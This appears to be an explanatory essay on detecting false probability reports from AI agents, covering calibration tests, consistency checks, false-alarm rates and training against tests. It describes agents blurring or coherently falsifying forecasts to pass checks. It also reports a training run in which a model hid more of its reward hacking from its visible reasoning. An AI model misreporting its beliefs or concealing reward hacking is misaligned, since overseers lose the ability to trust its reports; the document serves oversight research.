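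An informed agent can also pass a calibration test while hiding most of what it knows. Suppose an expert knows that the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the other half. The expert could report 70% on three quarters of the 90% days and one quarter of the 10% days, and 30% on the rest. It rains on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the days with the higher forecast and 30% of the others, so the forecasts are calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) proves in a more general setting that a calibration test permits this kind of blurring in the long run. The Brier score penalises it, with an average of 0.21 for the blurred forecasts against 0.09 for honest ones. But a supervisor who sees only 0.21 can't tell whether the expert is hiding information or the weather is hard to predict.

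Some ways around these limits use more than one forecast per outcome. *On Comparison Of Experts* describes a test for two forecasters, one who knows the true process and one who knows nothing. The test identifies the informed forecaster unless the two made similar forecasts. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that tests of a single forecaster can also reject an ignorant one, but only if they use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. For such a test, the supervisor would have to ask the agent what it would believe after results that might never occur.

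*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and examines whether only informed forecasters would accept it. This approach applies less directly to an AI agent, because the supervisor would first have to know what the agent values.

### Checking answers against one another

Asking related questions is also a practical way to catch false reports before any outcome is known. Paleka and Sudhir tested language models with ten consistency checks. In the simplest check, a model gives probabilities for a claim and its negation in separate queries, and the two should add up to 1.

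They measure a violation by how much a trader could be sure to earn from it. The trader changes the model's probabilities as if they were prices in a market. If the trader moves the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′, the market pays log p′ − log p, which is negative if the trader moved it the wrong way. For a claim and its negation with stated probabilities a and b, the largest guaranteed profit is

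−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Suppose a model gives its patch a 0.5 chance of being correct and a 0.6 chance of being faulty. The square roots are √0.2 = 0.447 and √0.3 = 0.548, which sum to 0.995, so the profit is about 0.01. The trader earns it by lowering the first probability to 0.449 and the second to 0.551. If the patch is correct, the trader loses log(0.5/0.449) on the first question and earns log(0.449/0.4) on the second, because the chance that the patch is not faulty has risen from 0.4 to 0.449. The net profit is the same if the patch is faulty.

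Paleka and Sudhir count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, since smaller profits may come from ordinary noise between runs. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from a total of 1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057.

Another check compares a forecast with the average of the model's own conditional forecasts:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × (1 − P(B)).

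Suppose an agent gives its patch a 0.8 chance of being correct and a 0.7 chance of passing the test suite. It also gives the patch a 0.9 chance of being correct if it passes and a 0.3 chance if it fails. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, which doesn't match the 0.8 it reported.

This tests the martingale property before the evidence arrives. Because the agent supplies its own probability for each result, a mistaken model of the evidence cannot explain a failure, as it could for Molavi's agents. Yamin and colleagues ran a similar check on medical questions and found that models usually failed it by a wide margin.

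Comparing an agent's answers to related questions can catch false reports that belief-path tests miss. An agent that adds 0.1 to every probability has a coherent belief path, but its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.2. An agent that raises the probability of good news and lowers the probability of bad news to match would still pass that check. Asking more questions makes false answers harder to keep consistent, but a coherent set of false answers passes every check of this kind.

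Paleka and Sudhir found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, while other checks had little predictive value. One reason may be that an ignorant forecaster can pass some checks more easily than others, which makes those checks a worse guide to skill. For example, a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation check, but it fails the rule that P(A) × P(B | A) must equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

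These correlations compare whole forecasting systems, built on models that newer ones have since replaced. They do not show whether a system's inconsistent answers are more likely to be wrong than its other answers, which a supervisor would need to know to catch a particular false report.

### How many alarms are right

Even a test with good power can produce mostly false alarms if few agents are faulty. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the excess-movement test detected a mild overreactor 62% of the time with 100 paths. Suppose a supervisor tests 10,000 agents, 1% of which have a fault that the test detects at that rate, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The test would flag about 62 faulty agents and 495 sound ones.

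| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fault | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| Not at fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 62 of the 557 flags (11%) are correct. Passing the test offers only modest reassurance, since it lowers the chance that an agent is at fault from 1% to 0.4%.

Testing the flagged agents again on new tasks would help. If the two results are independent, about 38 faulty agents and 25 sound ones would fail both tests, so 61% of the remaining flags would be right. The results would not be independent if sound agents failed for a lasting reason, such as noisy readings or a context that keeps losing evidence, because they would fail the second test too. The supervisor would then have to investigate in another way, for instance by restoring the deleted text.

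Running several tests at once makes false alarms more common. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would flag a sound agent 18.5% of the time. The supervisor can keep the overall rate at 5% or less by giving each test a rate of 1.25%, though this reduces each test's power. Averaging several bets, as Ramdas and colleagues suggest, also keeps the overall rate at 5%.

If an agent's false reports are perfectly coherent, the test flags it at the same 5% rate as a sound agent. It would flag five out of 100 such agents, along with the 495 sound ones. Only 1% of the flags would be right, the same as if the supervisor had picked agents at random.

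### Training against the test

If an agent fails the test, developers might train it until it passes. The training could improve the agent's reasoning, but it could also just teach the agent to produce numbers that look coherent. The test can't distinguish these outcomes, because both remove the pattern it detects.

A small training run at Google is analogous, though it involved written reasoning rather than stated probabilities. Google used the run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines reward hacking in the run, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

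During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while hacking-related features of the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the frequency of those features tracks the amount of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run after Google stopped making the reasoning visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions during the first run. Anyone judging the first run only by the model's words would have thought hacking was becoming rarer.

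Paleka and Sudhir provide more direct evidence about probabilities, though they adjusted a model's forecasts rather than training the model. Their system generated questions related to the original question and changed the forecasts to remove the profit a trader could make from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the system used but not on others, and they did not become more accurate. A developer who trains an agent for coherence should therefore keep some checks out of training. If the agent improves only on the checks it trained on, it has probably not learned to reason more coherently.
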